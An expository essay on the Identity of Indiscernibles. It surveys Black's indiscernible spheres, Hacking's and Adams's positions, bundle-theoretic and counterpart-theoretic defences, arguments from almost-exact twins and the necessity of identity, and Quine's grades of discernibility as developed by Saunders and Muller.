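Each occurrence of A has the same sounds before and after it as every other, yet A seems to occur infinitely many times. L asks whether this universe contains anything more than four sounds that each occur once. K objects that this changes the facts, because Ayer's series has no first sound, but if four sounds each occur only once, one of them must come first. L replies that one must come first only if time forms a line. Time could be a circle, even if each sound has memories that fix which sound came before it. D would come before A, A before B, B before C, and C before that same D.

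Muller considers whether someone living in this universe could count the sounds. Suppose she makes a stroke on paper whenever she hears A. If the number of strokes grows, the universe is not the same after each cycle, so time is not circular. If time is circular, she hears A only once in her life and will report one sound. Muller accepts that the circular universe contains a single A and poses no threat to the Identity of Indiscernibles. This doesn't commit him to L's further claim that Ayer's endless series is the same universe under another description.

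### Hacking's conclusion

Hacking argues that no possible universe in space and time has to be described in a way that breaks the Identity of Indiscernibles, because someone like L can always find a description that keeps it. Possible worlds therefore cannot refute the principle. They cannot establish it either, because some of these universes can be described in a way that breaks it, as K's descriptions do.

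Russell built the principle into his definition of identity, but Wittgenstein thought that the definition failed. Hacking suggests that pursuing such logical questions might also decide whether the principle is true. Hacking himself proposes that the principle, as Leibniz meant it, is a truth *about* all possible worlds and how they can be described, rather than a truth *in* each of them. Leibniz *could not* describe a world that broke the laws of logic, whereas he *would not* describe a world as containing two indiscernible things, since another description is always available.

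This claim is weaker than A's claim in Black's dialogue that the supposition of two indiscernible spheres is meaningless, because Hacking allows that K's description makes sense. On Adams's reading of Hacking, the two-sphere description is not exactly false, but the same possible state of affairs could "just as truly" be described as containing one sphere, so there is no objective fact about how many spheres there are. Adams notes that this is not quite the Identity of Indiscernibles, but he thinks it rejects non-qualitative thisness at least as deeply as Leibniz did, because on this view everything that belongs to the reality and not to the description is qualitative.

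Adams's reading fits Hacking's remark about the chessboard, that the rival descriptions disagree only on the point at issue, how many squares there are. It fits less well with the suggestion that logic might settle the principle. If a logical argument proved the principle, K's description would be false, so the two descriptions would no longer be equally true. Hacking can avoid this conflict by saying that logic would settle which way of describing things to adopt. The principle would then be a rule for describing universes, as his closing remarks suggest.

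It also matters which principle L is protecting. Caulton and Butterfield, in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011), think Hacking seems to have had a strong version in mind, under which every object must have some qualitative description that fits nothing else. Other philosophers think it is enough if two objects stand in a qualitative relation that neither has to itself, such as being ten diameters apart. K's drops meet this weaker requirement, so someone who accepts it can agree with K that there are two drops and doesn't need L's redescriptions.

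### A sphere two diameters from itself

L's circular time has a counterpart in space, but Hacking explicitly made the point only about time. The spatial idea goes back to Black's dialogue, where A's walker returns to the starting point rather than to a duplicate of it. Adams, crediting Black's page in a footnote, then wrote the version for iron globes as something that Hacking *could* say.

In Adams's version, the most that God could create of Black's universe is a globe with certain qualities that can be reached by travelling two diameters in a straight line from a globe with those same qualities. This can be described as two globes in ordinary flat (Euclidean) space, where a straight line never returns to its start, or as one globe in a space so tightly curved that the journey leads back to the same globe. On Hacking's behalf, Adams says that the choice between these descriptions makes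 no difference to "the way things could really be".

The curved space lets L treat Black's two spheres as one without contradiction. Each of Black's spheres is two diameters from the other and not two diameters from itself. If L simply crossed out the second sphere and kept both statements, the remaining sphere would both be and not be two diameters from itself. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* warns about this contradiction in general terms and shows how to avoid it. Before merging two objects, one must change the facts so that each has the relation to itself as well as to the other. A curved space makes the corresponding change, because a straight journey of two diameters can take a traveller from the sphere back to itself. Which spaces allow this while keeping everything else the same is a further question of geometry.

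Adams regards this as Hacking's most telling point, because the usual argument from Black's universe depends on the axiom that nothing can be at a distance from itself. On that argument, there are two spheres because they are some distance apart, not because they have different properties. In a curved space, as Adams puts it, an individual can be distant from itself, so distance does not prove that there are two. The axiom was open to doubt even without curved space. Adams notes that the medieval philosopher William of Ockham denied that it is a necessary truth.

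### Adams's two replies

Adams first replies that K doesn't need absolute space. Even if places are nothing more than relations among objects, it would be enough if some spatial relations were basic facts about a universe, not derived from anything else. Suppose it is a basic fact about Black's universe that one can travel from a globe to an exactly similar globe along a *Euclidean* straight line. Such a line never returns to its starting point, so the globe at the end must be a second globe.

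This reply requires several assumptions about geometry. A difference in geometry must be enough by itself to make two possible universes different, so that nobody could correctly describe the same path both as straight in a Euclidean space and as straight in a curved one. The geometry of a universe must not depend on which laws best explain how its objects behave. It must also not depend on how many objects there are, since K would otherwise be arguing in a circle. Adams has only intuitive grounds for rejecting these assumptions but, like Hacking, is inclined to reject them.

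Adams favours a second reply. The most obvious difference between the two descriptions is that one has two globes and the other has one, and Adams asks why that cannot be a real difference in its own right. On this view, we do not need the distance between the globes to explain why there are two. In Black's example, it seems clear that there would be two globes, although they would share every qualitative property.

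To support this, Adams imagines that we live on one of the globes and our indiscernible twins live on the other. If we said that this globe is not identical with that one, we would understand what we meant, and if we were right we would be stating a fact about reality. Our ability to refer to a particular globe does not establish the whole of Adams's conclusion, since Leibniz could agree that we refer to things without knowing their full qualitative description. Adams also needs the judgment that the two globes could be distinct without any qualitative difference, which Leibniz denies.

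The second reply commits K to non-qualitative thisness. Hacking would say that Adams merely asserts that there are two spheres, and in a sense Adams agrees, since he thinks the difference in number needs no further explanation. Hacking wants a reason to say that there are two spheres, while Adams wants a reason to deny that a universe with two spheres differs from a universe with one. Neither can shift the burden of proof to the other without first settling whether number is a basic fact.

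In a footnote, Adams qualifies his support for this reply, saying that it is highly plausible if physical objects are basic features of reality. He is inclined to agree with Leibniz that physical objects are derived from appearances, so he doubts that iron globes have basic thisnesses. He is more confident that there could be two indiscernible minds or mental events. His separate argument from twins that differ very slightly may persuade even someone unmoved by the bare intuition about globes.

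### Muller's reply

Muller objects that Hacking has confused three questions: how many objects there are in a given universe, how anybody could find out, and whether the objects, if there are several, also differ qualitatively. Muller thinks that the Identity of Indiscernibles concerns the third question, which arises only once the first has the answer "more than one". A description that leaves the number open is an incomplete description of the example.

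For the globes, this means the description must specify the structure of the space. A traveller who leaves Castor and reaches an exactly similar sphere after two miles may not know whether it is Pollux or Castor again. Muller says this is only a limit on what the traveller knows. According to Muller, a Euclidean universe with two spheres and a closed universe with one are two possible universes, and Hacking was wrong to treat them as one universe under two descriptions. Muller credits Adams with this point about spatial structure, but Adams thinks the two universes are distinct because they differ in the number of globes. He was inclined to reject the assumption that a difference in geometry is enough by itself to make two universes distinct.

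Muller also objects to talk of a sphere being at a distance from itself. In mathematics, the distance between points p and q obeys this rule:

d(p, q) > 0 if and only if p ≠ q

The distance from a place to itself is therefore zero in every space with such a distance, including a closed one. A traveller may cover two miles on the way back to Castor, but that is the length of the journey, and the distance from Castor to itself is still zero. Someone who walks in a circle in ordinary space also makes a journey of some length and returns to the same sphere.

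This correction limits what L may claim. If distance means the length of the shortest route, "every sphere is two miles from a sphere" is false of a single sphere, even in closed space. L must instead claim that from every sphere a straight journey of two miles leads to a sphere, which can be true in both universes. Adams's version for the globes already describes reaching a globe by travelling in a straight line, so Muller's correction doesn't affect it.

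Muller also disputes the charge that K begs the question. Hacking had said that a relationist cannot establish that every drop is ten diameters from a drop without first establishing that there are two. Muller replies that if the question is whether there are two drops, K was entitled to assume the answer, because without two drops there is no challenge to the Identity of Indiscernibles. He also denies that relationism makes objects come first and distances afterwards. He argues that objects simply have their spatial relations, just as they have their masses and shapes, and do not "determine" any of them.

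This second point is better because it challenges the step on which L's case depends. If a relationist can treat distances as given along with objects, K may include them in the description from the start. The accusation that Hacking confuses how many objects there are with how one could find out is less convincing. Hacking says that the two descriptions disagree only about the number of objects, and he denies that this is a disagreement about the universe. He does not say that there is a hidden number the traveller cannot discover. To show that there are really two universes, Muller needs the structure of space to be a fact independent of how we choose to describe objects and their laws. That is close to the assumption behind Adams's first reply, and Hacking rejects it.

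## Other one-object descriptions, and the argument from slight differences

Adams's version of Hacking's reply turns two globes into one by curving space. Later philosophers kept the space of Black's universe flat and still described it as containing only one object. John O'Leary-Hawthorne suggested in 1995 that there is one sphere in two places at once. Katherine Hawley considered a single object, not itself a sphere, that fills both spherical regions.

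Hawley (2009) also proposed ground rules for this debate in *Identity and Indiscernibility*. According to Muller, Hawley wants a critic of the principle to begin with a "qualitative arrangement", meaning facts that don't immediately settle what is identical with what, or what is part of what. The critic must then argue that the arrangement contains two indiscernible objects. For Black's universe, the arrangement could be that iron fills two spherical regions whose centres are two miles apart, and that there is nothing anywhere else.

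Someone who accepts this arrangement can still defend the Identity of Indiscernibles in three ways. The *identity defence* is that Black's universe contains just one sphere, an object of the same kind as the supposed two. L and O'Leary-Hawthorne both give this defence. The *discerning defence* is that there are two spheres, but they differ in some qualitative respect. The *summing defence* is that there is one object of a different kind, with no parts.

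Discerning defences usually rely on the distance between the spheres, and Hawley thinks doing so is circular. Anthony Shiver relies on location instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shiver treats a sphere as a sum of properties and finds three spheres in Black's universe. Two have different locations, while the third has no location and consists of the properties the other two share. This helps only if being in a particular place counts as a qualitative property. Hawley concludes that no defence of the principle is entirely satisfactory.

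### One sphere in two places

O'Leary-Hawthorne's proposal comes from the *bundle theory*, which holds that an object is nothing more than a bundle of universals. A universal is a quality that many things can share, such as redness. Swenson and Rettler (2019), in *Bundle Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, give the example of redness being wholly present in both a painting on the wall and a cup in someone's hand. Curtis (2014), in *The Rumble in the Bundle*, finds the theory attractive because it needs only one basic kind of thing and because it explains how two objects can be of the same type.

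Black's spheres seem to refute the theory, because it appears to imply the Identity of Indiscernibles:

1. An object consists of exactly the universals that it has.
2. No two objects consist of exactly the same things.
3. So no two objects have exactly the same universals.

In *The Bundle Theory of Substance and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (1995), O'Leary-Hawthorne argues that Black's example does not refute this reasoning. If a single universal can be in two places, so can a bundle of universals. So when we imagine Black's universe, we may be imagining one bundle two miles away from itself.

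In Adams's one-globe universe, a traveller returns to the same globe by going all the way round space. Here, space is flat and the traveller never turns back, but still reaches the same sphere, just as the red in the cup is the same red as in the painting. Muller's point that a place is always at zero distance from itself doesn't rule this out, because the one sphere occupies two distinct places.

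That answer requires places, but Black's A did not believe in places over and above the things in them. In the dialogue by Calosi and Varzi, A therefore takes "in two places" to mean only that the sphere is at a distance from itself, and treats distance as a basic relation. B then asks about the sum of the "two" spheres. If there is only one sphere, the sum of it and itself is that sphere. But the iron fills two regions, so the sum should have twice the volume of a sphere and should not be spherical. A admits that being in two places at once leads to oddities but does not try to resolve this one.

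### Could one have changed without the other?

Dean Zimmerman raised a different objection in 1997, also in a dialogue between A and B. Suppose a symmetrical universe contains only two exactly similar electrons, and its laws leave some events to chance. Even if the electrons never differ, one of them could have swerved while the other went straight on. B argues that if there is only one electron in two places, nothing can be true of "the one" and false of "the other".

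Zimmerman's A answers with David Lewis's *counterpart theory*, on which what an object could have done depends on what its counterparts do in other possible worlds. A counterpart is a different object that resembles it closely enough. One electron in two places might have two counterparts in some other world, and those two might go different ways. A gives up when B replies that this shows only that one electron could have been two. B wanted this electron to have a possible future that the other lacks, but if they are the same electron, they have the same counterparts.

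Curtis thinks A gave up too soon. If the electrons are indiscernible, B must also agree that each could have done whatever the other could. A therefore needs only a world in which one electron swerves, another goes straight, and both are counterparts of the original. One might object that the straight-moving electron resembles the original more closely, but Curtis replies that not every difference in resemblance matters. If you have gum on your shoe, a duplicate of you without the gum could still be your counterpart.

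Swenson and Rettler's A explains how the words "the one" and "the other" could work if both refer to a single sphere. Lewis had observed that the Great Western Railway could have been longer, even though it was identical to a line of track that could not have been, because the two names select different counterparts of the same thing. "The one" and "the other" don't differ in this way, but A argues that listeners interpret a claim about what is possible in a way that makes it true, if they can. They therefore pick a warmer counterpart when someone says that one sphere could have warmed up, and an unchanged counterpart when the speaker adds that the other could have stayed as it was.

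With these replies, the bundle theorist can say everything Zimmerman's B wanted to say about what could have happened, but must accept that one thing could have been two. Anyone who thinks identical things could not have been distinct will see that as a reason to reject the replies.

### Two places, three places, and instances of bundles

Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra pointed out another difficulty in 2004. A universe might have one bundle in two places that are two miles apart, or one bundle in three places that are each two miles from the other two. The obvious description of the three-place universe is that there are x, y and z, each two miles from the others, but this is also true of the two-place universe if x, y and z can all be the same bundle.

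Curtis tries to tell a universe with two places from one with three by their planes of mirror symmetry. In Curtis's flat diagram, the mirror lines cross at right angles for two places and at 60 degrees for three. In three dimensions, however, these angles do not separate the two universes. With two places, every plane through both centres is a plane of symmetry, so some of these planes meet at 60 degrees. With three places, the plane through all three centres is a plane of symmetry at right angles to the others.

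A small change repairs the argument. If the sphere is in two places, the plane halfway between them is a plane of symmetry that doesn't touch the sphere in either place. If it is in three places, every plane of symmetry passes through the sphere in at least one of them. So the universes differ qualitatively. But the repaired argument still uses a plane in empty space, so a bundle theorist who rejects places would have to express the difference another way.

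Rodriguez-Pereyra gives up the premise that no two objects consist of the same things. On his version of the bundle theory, an object is an *instance* of a bundle, not the bundle itself. A bundle can be in many places at once, but each instance can be in only one, so Black's universe contains one bundle and two spheres. Curtis objects that it is unclear why only the bundle can be in two places at once, since it and its instance consist of the same universals. Whether or not Rodriguez-Pereyra can meet this objection, the bundle theory alone does not settle how many spheres there are, because that also depends on whether an object is a bundle or an instance of one.

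### Does "one sphere in two places" add anything?

Calosi and Varzi argue that it does not. In their dialogue, B begins with two indiscernible molecules of water, which A counts as one molecule in two places. B asks whether a drop and an ocean would then contain the same amount of water, one molecule. A answers a similar question about gold by distinguishing the number of gold molecules from how widely gold is present. A says a mountain of gold contains more gold than a leaf because gold is more widely present in it, even if the number of molecules is the same.

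B next imagines a universe with seven particles, one quark of each of six kinds and one electron, each in one place. In a second universe, the same seven particles are present many times over. B first suggests that the second universe could be ours. A objects that our particles have different relations to their surroundings, so they are not indiscernible and there are far more than seven. B accepts this and stipulates that all the particles of each kind in the second universe are indiscernible.

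A says that the two universes differ because in the second, each particle is at a distance from itself. B answers that A may say only that a particle is at a distance from a particle *of that kind*, which would also be true if there were two particles. Since A had denied in Black's dialogue that adding twins makes a verifiable difference, A cannot count this distance as a verifiable difference either, and concludes that the two universes are the same. By the same reasoning, a universe with one sphere in two places is the same as one with one sphere in one place, so A has gained nothing by talking about two places.

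The argument works against a bundle theorist who keeps A's old standard, but A could have abandoned that standard and said that these universes differ because a sphere is two miles from a sphere only in Black's, while still denying that Black's contains two spheres. B is right that this doesn't settle whether there is one sphere or two. A can consistently reject Black's description by saying that there is one sphere in two places, but to justify this, A needs the bundle theory or some other reason to believe that an object can be at a distance from itself.

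### One scattered object without parts

The summing defence avoids the problem about volume. On this description, Black's universe contains a single object that fills both spherical regions, so its volume is that of both regions together. Unlike a chess set, which is scattered because its parts are in different places, this object is a *simple*, meaning that it has no parts. Since it is not a sphere and has no parts that could be spheres, the question of whether two spheres could be exactly alike does not arise.

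The drawback is that Black's universe then contains no spheres at all. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that many would expect a simple to occupy a connected region, without gaps. A defender can reject that expectation, since the definition of a simple doesn't mention gaps. But they also need a reason to deny that the iron in one region is a thing in its own right. If their only reason is that the two pieces of iron are exactly alike, it no longer applies once the pieces differ slightly.

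### Almost exact twins

Adams builds an argument on such slight differences. Nobody doubts that there could be two iron globes, alike except that one has a small chemical impurity. Adams thinks that a slight change in colour or composition does not affect whether two objects can stand in a given spatial relation. So if the globes are possible with the impurity, they should be possible without it, and then they would be exactly alike. In its current entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three lines:

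1. There could be two objects that share almost all their qualitative properties.
2. If there could be two such objects, there could be two objects that share all their qualitative properties.
3. So there could be two objects that share all their qualitative properties.

Adams also gives a version about minds, in which distance does not matter. Suppose Adams has a twin elsewhere in the universe, and their lives and surroundings match until one night when both are 27. That night each dreams of a fire-breathing dragon, but Adams's dragon has ten horns and his twin's has seven. Neither takes much notice of the horns, and any accompanying differences are slight. The dreams differ, so Adams and his twin are two people. But surely both could have existed if Adams's dragon had also had seven horns. They would then have been two people with no qualitative difference between them.

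This argument assumes that Adams and the twin are the same two people in the imagined case as in the original one. It also assumes that either of them could have dreamed of a dragon with ten horns. If only Adams could have, that might itself be a qualitative difference between them. Adams therefore adds a third case, in which the twin's dragon has ten horns and Adams's has seven.

Adams supports these assumptions by considering the twins at 22, five years before the dreams. They are already two people, although nothing has yet happened to distinguish them. Adams argues that their being two cannot depend on a later event, so they would still have been two if the dreams had never differed. A later dream also could not settle which twin is which. The twins can match exactly until 27 and then differ only if the past does not fully determine the future, but Adams needs such a universe only to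 be possible.

### Stars that depend on the future

Swenson and Rettler discuss an example from the philosopher Hughes that makes the point about time more vivid. A symmetrical universe appears to contain two groups of 10 million stars, one on each side, with each star exactly duplicated in the other group. If the universe stays symmetrical forever, someone who thinks Black's universe contains one sphere in two places must count only 10 million stars. Suppose instead that a single particle eventually appears on one side and breaks the symmetry. The particle does not create 10 million stars, so there must have been 20 million all along. The number of stars today would then depend on whether a particle turns up later.

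Swenson and Rettler's A accepts this and explains it by treating stars as extended in time, with different parts at different times. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and a surveyor who sees only that stretch cannot tell how many roads there are. Similarly, if the particle appears, each early part belongs to two stars, and if it never appears, each belongs to one. Curtis compares this to an amoeba that divides an instant before it ceases to exist. On this view, there were two overlapping amoebas throughout, but there would have been only one without the division.

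The explanation could also cover Adams's twins at 22, but it creates a new difficulty for the bundle theory. If a chair does not change for a few seconds, each of its momentary parts during that time is a bundle of the same universals, so the bundle theorist seems forced to say that they are all one part. Swenson and Rettler's A suggests dividing a chair's history only where its intrinsic qualities change, and admits that this needs more thought.

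### What follows if the count stays the same

Someone who describes exact twins as one object has to say whether the number of objects changes when the twins differ slightly. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that either answer has strange consequences.

If the number stays the same, one sphere in two places would be scratched in one place and smooth in the other, and so would have incompatible properties. A scattered simple could perhaps be scratched in one region and smooth in another without contradiction, just as a carpet can be red in one corner and blue in another. But then the summing defence would apply to objects that anyone can tell apart. The entry warns that this could lead to the view that the whole universe is one simple object.

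Suppose instead that the number of spheres changes, and that the exact twins were one sphere in a curved space. The entry describes a row of equally spaced spheres that are exactly alike, except that one has a scratch. To make the case specific, let the row be endless and let the scratch face one neighbour, so that the two directions along the row differ. Every sphere then has its own position relative to the scratch, so under the identity defence they are all distinct. Without the scratch, the spheres would be indiscernible, and under the defence the row would be one sphere in a space that closes up on itself. The defence therefore implies that space would have had a different shape if the sphere had not been scratched.

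That is hard to believe if the shape of space is a fact about the universe. Hacking can avoid saying it, because he does not claim that the smooth row *must* be one sphere in a closed space. He can still describe it as an endless row and add that the other description is just as true. His position has a milder but still odd consequence, which is that the scratched universe definitely contains more than one sphere, but without the scratch there would have been no definite fact that it did.

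### Three spheres in a line

The entry also describes three exactly similar spheres in a line, with the outer two equally far from the middle one. The outer spheres are indiscernible, so the identity defence treats them as one. That leaves two spheres, which the entry takes to be indiscernible, so the defence must treat them as one too. The defence therefore ends with a single sphere, even though the middle sphere originally differed from the outer two by having a neighbour on each side.

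Whether all three spheres collapse into one depends on how the defender merges the outer two. If the line closes into a loop, each of the two remaining spheres has the other on both sides, and nothing distinguishes them. But the loop doesn't describe the row faithfully, because L is supposed to keep every general truth except the disputed number, and "Some sphere has a neighbour on one side only" is true of the row and false of the loop.

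L could instead treat the row like the chessboard and cut it with a mirror through the centre of the middle sphere, leaving one whole sphere and half of another. A half-sphere against a mirror is discernible from a whole sphere, so the merging stops there. The example therefore shows that a defender cannot simply keep merging whatever looks alike, and that the smaller universe may contain half-objects that were not in the original, but it doesn't refute every identity defence.

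### The argument from the necessity of identity

According to the earlier entry, Adams's paper contains a second argument, one that relies on logic instead of the strangeness of particular cases. It uses the *necessity of identity*, the principle that if x and y are one thing, they could not have been two. Let A and B be spheres that are alike except that A has a scratch. ◇ means "possibly" and □ means "necessarily".

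1. A has a scratch and B does not, so A ≠ B.
2. A could have lacked the scratch, and then A and B would have been indiscernible.
3. Suppose that the Identity of Indiscernibles is a necessary truth. Then A and B could have been one sphere: ◇(A = B).
4. By the necessity of identity, if they had been one sphere, they would necessarily have been one: ◇□(A = B).
5. Whatever is possibly necessary is true. So A = B, which contradicts step 1.

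Step 5 relies on a principle about possibility that holds in the logical systems B and S5. If things could have gone differently, then even if they had, they could have gone as they actually did. If A and B had been one sphere and could not have been two, then the actual universe, in which they are two, would not have been possible, contrary to this principle.

The argument needs only a difference that A could have lacked, so it would also work with a difference in temperature or a speck of rust. Its conclusion is that the Identity of Indiscernibles is not a necessary truth. Someone who wants to keep the principle can reject the necessity of identity, as counterpart theorists do. Swenson and Rettler's A says that two spheres of slightly different temperatures could have had the same temperature, because one sphere in two places could be a counterpart of both.

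A defender who accepts the necessity of identity must instead reject step 2. A might have lacked the scratch, and B might have existed just as it is, but on this view the two could not have happened together with everything else unchanged. The defender then has to explain why the scratch on one sphere should affect whether the other exists.

### Do the almost exact twins do any work?

Rodriguez-Pereyra thinks that indiscernible objects are possible, but in 2017 he objected to the second premise of Adams's argument, the step from almost exact twins to exact ones. Such a step is not valid for every kind of property. Two sets can share almost all their members, but they cannot share all of them, because sets with the same members are one set.

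Adams supports the step with the idea that slight changes don't affect what is possible. Suppose one sphere is at 20 degrees and the other at 21. Knowing only that one of them could have had a slightly different temperature doesn't establish that the two could have matched, because the warmer sphere might have been at 22 degrees or 20.5 instead. To reach exact twins, Adams needs a stronger principle, such as that if each of two things could have a certain set of intrinsic properties, both could have them together. But that principle leads to exact twins without starting from almost exact ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the objection, either the premise lacks adequate support or the argument does not need the almost exact twins.

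Adams could reply that he meant *any* slight change, including the one that makes the spheres match. The premise would then follow, but a defender of the Identity of Indiscernibles could refuse to include that change, because whether it is possible is the point in dispute. A bundle theorist has a reason to refuse, since on that theory objects with the same constituents are one object, just as sets with the same members are one set. Adams's example still has some value for someone with no such theory, because it is hard to see why the warmer sphere could cool to 20.5 degrees, or 20.1, but not to 20 while the other sphere exists.

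Rodriguez-Pereyra prefers to argue by removing objects instead of altering them. In his *subtraction argument*, from a book published in 2022, he assumes that two objects can share all their intrinsic qualities, and so that the strongest version of the Identity of Indiscernibles is false. Suppose two such spheres exist in a universe with a wooden cube that is closer to one of them. The spheres differ in their relations to the cube, so even a defender of the middle version can agree that there are two. If the spheres are symmetrically and independently related to each other in space, time and causation, there could also be a universe that contains only them, where they would share every qualitative property, including their relations.

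Lewis held that we can combine duplicates of things from different possible worlds into a further world, and some philosophers have used this to argue for objects that are intrinsically alike. Rodriguez-Pereyra objects that if the original things are duplicates of each other, one object at a distance from itself could serve as the duplicate of both. The subtraction argument avoids this problem because it starts with two spheres in one universe, and the cube establishes that there are two before anyone removes it.

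Hacking can ask whether "two" still describes what remains after this removal, as he did with Kant's. But he now has to explain why removing a cube that never touched either sphere should affect the number of spheres. A bundle theorist who counts one sphere in two places would have to say that without the cube there would have been one sphere fewer. Hacking would say that without the cube there would have been no fact about whether there were two spheres or one.

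## Weak discernibility: two spheres told apart by a relation

Someone can keep the Identity of Indiscernibles and still accept that Black's universe contains two spheres. The philosopher of physics Simon Saunders agrees that the spheres share every qualitative property, but argues that a relation tells them apart, since each sphere is two miles from the other but not from itself. A makes this point in Black's dialogue, and B dismisses it because it gives neither sphere a property that the other lacks. On Saunders's view, telling the spheres apart doesn't require such a property.

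### Quine's three grades

Saunders took the idea from Quine, who in 1976 distinguished three ways of telling two objects apart.

Two objects are *absolutely discernible* if some description is true of one and false of the other. A red ball and a blue cube are absolutely discernible, since only the ball is red. Three spheres at the corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 units are too, because each has its neighbours at a different pair of distances.

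Two objects are *relatively discernible* if some relation holds from the first to the second but not from the second to the first. Suppose a single sound repeats at equal intervals for ever, with no first or last occurrence. Every occurrence has the same sounds before and after it, so no description fits only one of them. But of any two occurrences, one is later than the other and not vice versa. Muller discusses this case, although he thinks "later" has no meaning if physics treats both directions of time alike.

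Two objects are *weakly discernible* if they stand in a symmetric relation to each other that neither bears to itself. A relation is symmetric if it holds in both directions whenever it holds in one, as "is two miles from" does. Black's spheres are weakly discernible because each is two miles from the other and neither is two miles from itself.

Each grade implies the next, and weak discernibility implies that there are two objects:

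absolutely discernible → relatively discernible → weakly discernible → two objects

1. If a is red and b is not, then the relation "x is red and y is not" holds from a to b but not from b to a.
2. If a relation holds from a to b but not from b to a, then a and b also stand in the relation "it holds between x and y in exactly one direction". That relation is symmetric. Nothing bears it to itself, because the two directions from a thing to itself are the same.
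3. If a has a relation to b that it does not have to itself, then a and b are not one object, by the Indiscernibility of Identicals.

None of these implications works in reverse. The repeated sounds are relatively but not absolutely discernible. Black's spheres are weakly but not relatively discernible, because swapping them is a symmetry. Any qualitative relation that holds from one sphere to the other therefore also holds in the opposite direction. Two exactly similar spheres in exactly the same place, if that is possible, would not even be weakly discernible.

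### Castor and Pollux again

Let D(x, y) mean "x is two miles from y", measured from centre to centre. Black's universe then gives four results.

| D(x, y) | y is Castor | y is Pollux |
|---|---|---|
| x is Castor | false | true |
| x is Pollux | true | false |

Swapping the names "Castor" and "Pollux" throughout the table leaves its contents the same. The table distinguishes a sphere's relation to the other sphere from its relation to itself, but it doesn't distinguish Castor from Pollux.

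Muller calls an object an *individual* if it has a property that distinguishes it from every other object, and a *relational* if only relations distinguish it. Objects that neither properties nor relations can distinguish are *indiscernibles* in his sense, which is narrower than the sense used for Black's spheres so far. Muller thinks that Castor and Pollux are relationals, and that Black knew about the distance between them but did not see that an object can be discernible without being an individual.

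Muller therefore defends a version of the principle on which no two objects can be alike in both their properties and their relations. He usually takes "can" to mean "can under the laws of nature". This claim is weaker than the one Black attacked, since a universe of two iron spheres might be metaphysically possible even if our laws rule it out.

In *Are quantum particles objects?* (2006), Saunders applies the idea to particles. Physicists had usually thought that only quantum particles could be indistinguishable, and some had concluded that indistinguishable particles are not objects. Saunders argues that classical particles can be indistinguishable too, and that indistinguishable particles, classical or quantum, can still count as objects, except for elementary bosons such as photons.

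Morganti's *Weak Discernibility, Quantum Mechanics and the Generalist Picture* (2008) explains why Saunders wants a relation of this kind. Saunders holds that purely descriptive concepts are adequate for describing reality, so a complete description never has to name a particular object. On this view, identity consists in satisfying the same descriptions. Someone who holds it cannot accept as a basic fact, as Adams does, that there are two spheres. Something in the general description of the universe must distinguish them, and the distance relation seems to do so.

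This position is between Leibniz's and Adams's. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* describes diversity on this view as weaker than individuality, because two objects can be distinct without either being an individual. Philosophers have defended this view for space-time points and quantum particles.

### Which predicates may discern

If any relation were allowed, "x is not identical with y" would make the spheres weakly discernible, because any two objects stand in that relation to each other and nothing stands in it to itself. The principle would then be true, but as trivially as in the two-line proof from "identical with Castor".

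Muller forbids three kinds of predicate in order to prevent this:

- predicates that make the principle trivial, such as those that contain the identity sign
- predicates that contain names, such as "is two miles from Pollux"
- predicates that break a symmetry of the arrangement

To illustrate the rule about symmetry, Muller places the spheres on a set of coordinates, with Castor at (0, 0, 0) and Pollux at (0, 2, 0). "Is at the origin" is true only of Castor. But if both spheres slide two miles along the axis, Pollux is at the origin instead, and no qualitative fact has changed. The predicate depends on where someone chose to put the origin. D satisfies the rule because sliding, turning or reflecting the whole arrangement doesn't change the distance between the spheres.

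The symmetry rule guarantees that Castor and Pollux are not individuals, because any property that belonged only to Castor would break the symmetry of swapping them. It does not guarantee that they are relationals, which depends on whether the arrangement contains a suitable relation.

Muller argues that D need not contain a hidden identity sign, even though it says that a distance *equals* two miles, because geometry can do without numbers. The mathematician David Hilbert based his geometry partly on the relation of one point lying between two others. In ordinary space, the relation "there is a point between x and y" is symmetric, holds between any two distinct places and never holds between a place and itself. A believer in absolute space can therefore call places relationals, just as Muller calls the spheres relationals.

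Muller treats Strawson's chessboard the same way. A half-turn of the board swaps squares c6 and f3, so no permitted property separates them. "Is to the left of" doesn't help, because the half-turn also swaps left and right. But c6 has b6, d6, c5 and c7 as its neighbours (the squares that share an edge with it), while f3 has e3, g3, f2 and f4. The relation "has different neighbours from" therefore holds between c6 and f3, but not between any square and itself. Muller concludes that the squares are weakly discernible, and that Strawson was wrong to assume that squares nobody can identify by description cannot be discerned qualitatively.

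### The limit of discernibility

Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew work out how the grades are related in *Identity and Discernibility in Philosophy and Logic* (2012). They separate the philosophical question of whether a language is adequate for describing the world from the mathematical question of which objects one can discern in it. For example, Black's spheres are not even weakly discernible in a language that has only the words "iron" and "spherical", but they become so if we add "is two miles from".

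One of their theorems is that weak discernibility is the most discerning of the non-trivial discernibility relations. If any of the others separates two objects in a given language, weak discernibility separates them in that language too. So a philosopher who wants every pair of objects to differ in some non-trivial way must require at least weak discernibility.

Ladyman and colleagues also prove that weak discernibility corresponds to discernibility in a language that has a name for every object. The spheres show why. If Castor is two miles from Pollux and Pollux is not two miles from itself, then in a language with names, "is two miles from Pollux" is true of Castor and false of Pollux. Conversely, suppose that only a description containing a name, such as "is two miles from Pollux", separates two objects. Then the relation "x and y are not two miles from exactly the same things" holds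 between them. This relation contains no name, is symmetric, and never holds between a thing and itself, so the two objects are weakly discernible.

This result supports A's claim in Black's dialogue that the traveller's names would reveal a difference in properties, since the relation D expresses the same fact without using the names. But those properties, such as being two miles from Pollux, are still not qualitative.

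### Is the argument circular?

Many philosophers object that the spheres must already be two before they can be at a distance from each other. Bertrand Russell made the general point in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), writing that "difference of relation presupposes two distinct terms". He inferred that a difference in relations cannot make two things distinct. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly held that individuals must exist before they can enter into relations. Steven French and Décio Krause used the objection against weak discernibility in 2006.

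Hawley develops the charge by considering two properties, being two miles from Castor and being two miles from Pollux. Pollux has only the first, and Castor has only the second. Hawley rejects the idea that the difference between these properties could be more fundamental than the difference between the spheres. The properties differ because the spheres differ, so it would be circular to say that the spheres differ because they have different properties.

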